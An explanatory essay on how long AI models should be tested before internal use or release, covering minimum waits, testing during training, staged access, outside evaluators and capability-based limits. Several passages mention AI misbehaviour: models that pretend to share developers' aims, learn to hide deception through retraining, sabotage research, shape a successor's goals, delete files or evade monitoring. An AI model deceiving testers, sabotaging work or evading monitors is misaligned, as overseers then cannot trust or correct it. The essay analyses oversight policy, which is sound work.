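The broad study takes time too, so tiering saves work only if enough projects share it. Suppose the broad study takes 36 months and each tiered review takes 10, while a separate EIS would take 26. For n projects, tiering takes less work when:

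36 + 10n < 26n, or n > 2.25

The agency has saved time overall by the third timber sale. By the sixth, its staff have spent 96 months on reviews instead of 156. The analysis also starts earlier, so a hydrologist who maps the unstable slopes before anyone has proposed a road will easily pass the timing test.

An official can shorten a review by deciding that an existing study already covers a new project. This is a mistake if the study is out of date or too general to cover the slope where the project would be built. Congress partly addressed this problem in 2023. An agency can now rely on a broad review for five years unless substantial new information appears. After that, it must re-evaluate the analysis before relying on it.

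If a project changes substantially after its EIS, or important new information turns up, the agency can write a supplement instead of starting again. Agencies issued final supplements for 106 actions from 2019 to 2024. The Council on Environmental Quality left them out of its median review times, partly because some had no notice of intent to measure from. Its figures therefore can't be used to measure how much time supplements save.

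### Studying a family of models

An AI company could do the same by studying a family of related models slowly and then checking each new release quickly. The slow study would cover questions that take months, such as whether the models help novices in a laboratory and whether the company's monitoring catches a misbehaving agent. The quick check would run automated tests on each new model and compare the results with those of the model in the study, and a large difference would trigger a supplement.

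Anthropic's last full generation of models lasted just under 13 months, with a release about every ten weeks. A 26-week study that began when the first model came out would be ready for the releases in weeks 30, 40 and 50, but too late for those in weeks 10 and 20. Starting the study during training, on checkpoints, would help most with the early models.

A study may not apply to a new model that differs more than the study assumed. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they grow about twelvefold in 13 months, so a finding that the models are too weak to do something could become outdated within one generation. Analysts can't tell from a model's name when this has happened, as Mythos Preview showed.

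The quick check can also miss a change that nobody wrote a test for. If the company sets the acceptable difference after seeing the results, it can always conclude that the old study still applies. It would be safer to fix the limit in advance and let an outside evaluator order the supplement.

Outsiders would also need to know which model the study covered. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that outsiders currently can't confirm that people are using the same system the company tested. One remedy is for the company to publish a hash of the tested model, which is a short code computed from the model's file. Any change to the file changes the code, so it would be harder for the company to swap in another model later.

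### Minimum waits

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) proposes that a company file each checkpoint's hash with an auditor and then wait at least 10 days before using that checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing. Lawmakers would set the period and might raise it to as much as 90 days, because some problems take longer to find in more capable models. These include problems that appear only in long tasks or when many agents work together.

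Training could continue during the wait. Wang considered blocking the next checkpoint as well, but thought companies would respond by saving fewer checkpoints for testers. Research ideas would also pile up during the pause, and capabilities might jump when training resumed.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has suggested a much longer wait, but only for using models in AI research. Under the proposal in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), companies could use a model for this research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. At Anthropic's recent release pace, its researchers would be using a model about four releases old. One aim is to delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals.

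In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a legal "speed limit" on AI that improves AI (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). His company is trying a short version of this limit, which Häggström (2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*) finds absurdly short. He imagines six more generations of Claude after AI begins to improve itself, for which 14 days each would total only 12 weeks.

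| Proposal | Length of wait | Clock starts | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Auditor receives the hash | All internal use except safety testing |
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | Training ends | Research to make future models more capable |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | Training ends | Research to make future models more capable |
| AI Futures Project | About nine months | Training ends | AI research |

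Ten or 14 days is enough for automated tests and perhaps a round with a panel of experts. GPT-4's testers reportedly needed about two months to discover dangerous capabilities, so a 60-day wait might end just as testers had something to report. A 90-day wait would leave developers about a month to retrain the model and test it again. Even 90 days is shorter than the 14 to 16 weeks between the cut-off date for Anthropic's summer risk report and METR's reviews of it.

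Anthropic can end its own trial at any time. Under Amodei's proposed law, a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Wang proposes letting the auditor release one named checkpoint early in an emergency, after which a public body would confirm or revoke the decision.

These waits would slow AI progress less than their supporters might hope. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

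Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has put off a training run by six weeks, which he thinks would delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days. His figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, as do Gould and Bostock's, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

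A wait can be worthwhile for testers even if it barely slows progress. A 60-day wait before a model starts doing research gives them 60 days to find out whether it cheats, regardless of when superintelligence arrives.

### Objections to waiting

The most common objection is that a company or country that waits will lose ground to its rivals. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

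Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that America has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that this matters more than a few months' lead in research. More computing power lets a country run more AI researchers and experiments at once. He says the argument could fail if, for instance, China pooled its computers and American companies could not. Lifland and colleagues add that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal.

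These replies are about competition between countries. An American company that voluntarily waits is clearly at a disadvantage against an American competitor that doesn't, which is a reason to require the same wait of both by law.

Waiting can also delay a fix. Suppose testers find on day nine of a 10-day wait that a model deletes files it shouldn't. Retraining the model changes its hash, so a strict version of Wang's rule would restart the wait. A manager might prefer to keep the flawed version and promise to fix the next one. Wang notes that the wait could instead be counted from an earlier checkpoint that is similar enough, but someone would have to judge the similarity. Her emergency exception helps when a patched model is needed to counter one that is already doing damage. The exception would need strict limits, given how far the Department of the Interior's emergency procedures can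 shorten an environmental review.

Companies will also argue about what counts as a new model. Under Wang's proposal, a family of models has to wait once any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model that completed a wait. Suppose "substantially" means five points on some index, and a company releases a series of models that each improve by two points. The third has to wait because it is six points above the last model that waited. If regulators instead compared each model with the one just before it, none would ever have to wait. Wang would also penalise a company that wrongly claimed its model was exempt.

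The hardest problem may be checking that companies are actually waiting. A company could run the new model on computers that no auditor watches, as Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. He wants companies to report regularly how they use their computing power, and outside auditors to verify the reports.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a log of each job, the computing power it used and the model it ran. They think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. The same disclosures would support a cap on the share of computing power used to make models more capable. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think such a cap is about as good as a delay before deployment, or slightly better,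 and would ideally use both.

### Starting the clock at public release

All four waits in the table could end before anyone outside the company has seen the model. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start a 60-day wait only when the company releases the model to the public. According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), Patel reasons that letting a model build its successor is riskier than letting customers use it, so a company that isn't confident enough to let customers use a model shouldn't let it build its successor. Brinton similarly proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research, but doesn't set a fixed number of days.

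Either rule would let thousands of outsiders look for problems before the model's most consequential use. It would also remove the company's advantage in keeping its best model to itself for three months. But a company in a hurry to start research might release the model sooner, which would give its testers less time to protect customers. For a model that is very good at breaking into computers, that risk could outweigh the benefits. Patel's rule would work better with a minimum testing period before release.

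### Testing during training

Testing can also start before the model is finished. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for this because a model can do harm while staff are using it, and thieves can steal it even if nobody is using it. Few rules have applied specifically to internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, and that much of the benefit and risk will arise there.

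Anthropic has described how developers could combine testing and training. If testers see a warning sign, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, they look quickly for a likely cause. Developers then return to an earlier point in fine-tuning and try again. They repeat this until the model appears to behave well, but change the plan if it keeps failing in the same way. They keep monitoring the model after rollout.

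Testing a model in rounds during training could give testers weeks or months without postponing the launch, and a redesign is cheapest at that stage. But the company sets the schedule and can skip a round when it is behind.

Repeated attempts also make a test less reliable. Suppose a test misses a certain kind of deception 10% of the time, and retraining never actually removes it. If developers try up to five times, the chance that the model passes at least once is:

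1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

This assumes that the test's errors are independent. Retraining might also teach the model to hide the deception. Testers can reduce this problem by reserving some tests for the final version.

### Staged access and standing reviews

Staged access gives a model to a small group before everyone else. Executive Order 14409 set up a version of this in the United States. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the order created a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities and a process for choosing "trusted partners" who get early access. Government agencies run both internally, so an outside researcher can't easily tell what a model has to pass or why one company got access before another.

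The restricted launch of GPT-5.6 that summer gave officials about two weeks. Anthropic also limited access to its newest models after a government review, according to Iran Herald's *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review*.

A developer can have months to analyze a model before releasing it to the public. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public for four months when the AI Futures Project published *Beware delaying public deployment*. The note also describes US export controls that delayed Claude Fable, which may explain why Anthropic rolled that model back over the summer. The note's main objection to delaying public release is that it does not slow development or use inside the company. Staff can spend those four months using the withheld model to build a better one. Meanwhile, the public falls further behind and is less likely to notice a problem.

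Early partners will also find only some of the problems. A bank that uses a model to look for security flaws in its own software may learn a lot about the model's hacking ability without learning anything about how it responds to a lonely teenager.

A standing review avoids the rush before each launch because the reviewers are already in place. Anthropic's regular risk reports are one example. Amodei would go further and require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. He also wants embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access.

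On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of groups but thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. Six people from Apollo were to spend four months inside OpenAI, long enough to cover about two releases at OpenAI's recent pace.

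By early December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, the dispute shows how even a full four-month review can fail if it covers too little of the work.

### The clocks in current rules

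Existing rules set several time limits, but most of them have little to do with how long testers get.

| Rule | Time limits |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | At least 20 business days for most evaluations |
| California's SB 53 | Safety report by release day; serious incidents within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life; summaries of risks from internal use every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule |
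| White House accord of September 2026 | Outside auditors by December 31, 2026; minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027 |

The EU figure is the closest to a minimum testing window. It comes from a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* found the same figure in AEF-1, a 2025 standard that applies it to "substantially novel systems".

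Twenty business days is a realistic target, because METR had almost exactly that long with GPT-5, between receiving access on July 10, 2025, and the release on August 7. It tested for three weeks and shared its first results on August 1, so OpenAI had six days to act on them. The EU code allows time for the evaluation itself, but a tester who finishes on the last day may have no time to object.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, mostly sets deadlines for companies to report what they already know. The summaries it requires every three months are useful because they cover models the public has never seen.

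*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) gives the dates that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to under the White House accord. An auditor who starts work on December 31 will have a place inside the company, but the deadline doesn't determine how long she will have to review the next model.

### Stopping at a level of capability

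The number of days chosen for any of these clocks may be wrong. A 60-day wait is too long for a trivial update and too short for a danger that takes 70 days to find. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on what models can do. Companies would agree not to pass a certain capability level until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI (quoted in Manheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

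Pachocki's main yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, testers note the probability p that the model gave to the one that actually came next, and then average over all N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own code, which it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7), and models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and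 0.68 (a perplexity of about 2).

On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits. They wrote that the company's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Their essay named no outside body to check whether a company had reached a limit or earned the right to pass it.

Companies would also have to agree on how to measure loss. Manheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total −ln(p) of 100 each. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.71. The second model would look close to Pachocki's danger zone only because of how it splits words. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this problem.

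Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his own company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The biggest is that it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's own capability index:

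| Comparison | Loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Nearly the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan's second concern is that a company could cheat by adjusting its training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. He also expects that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

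Kaplan would therefore also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He suggests combining these measures with Amodei's waiting period. The measures could help determine which models are different enough to need a wait, and the wait would give testers time to study those models.

A capability limit has no fixed length. It starts when a model reaches the agreed level and ends when the company can show that its monitoring is good enough, whether that takes a week or two years. Under an ordinary launch schedule, a safety researcher who needs another month has to persuade an executive to wait for her evidence. The executive couldn't go ahead without that evidence under a capability limit, so he would have good reason to give her the staff and computers to finish. He would also have a reason to press her to say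 the monitoring is good enough, so someone outside the company would need to check her answer.
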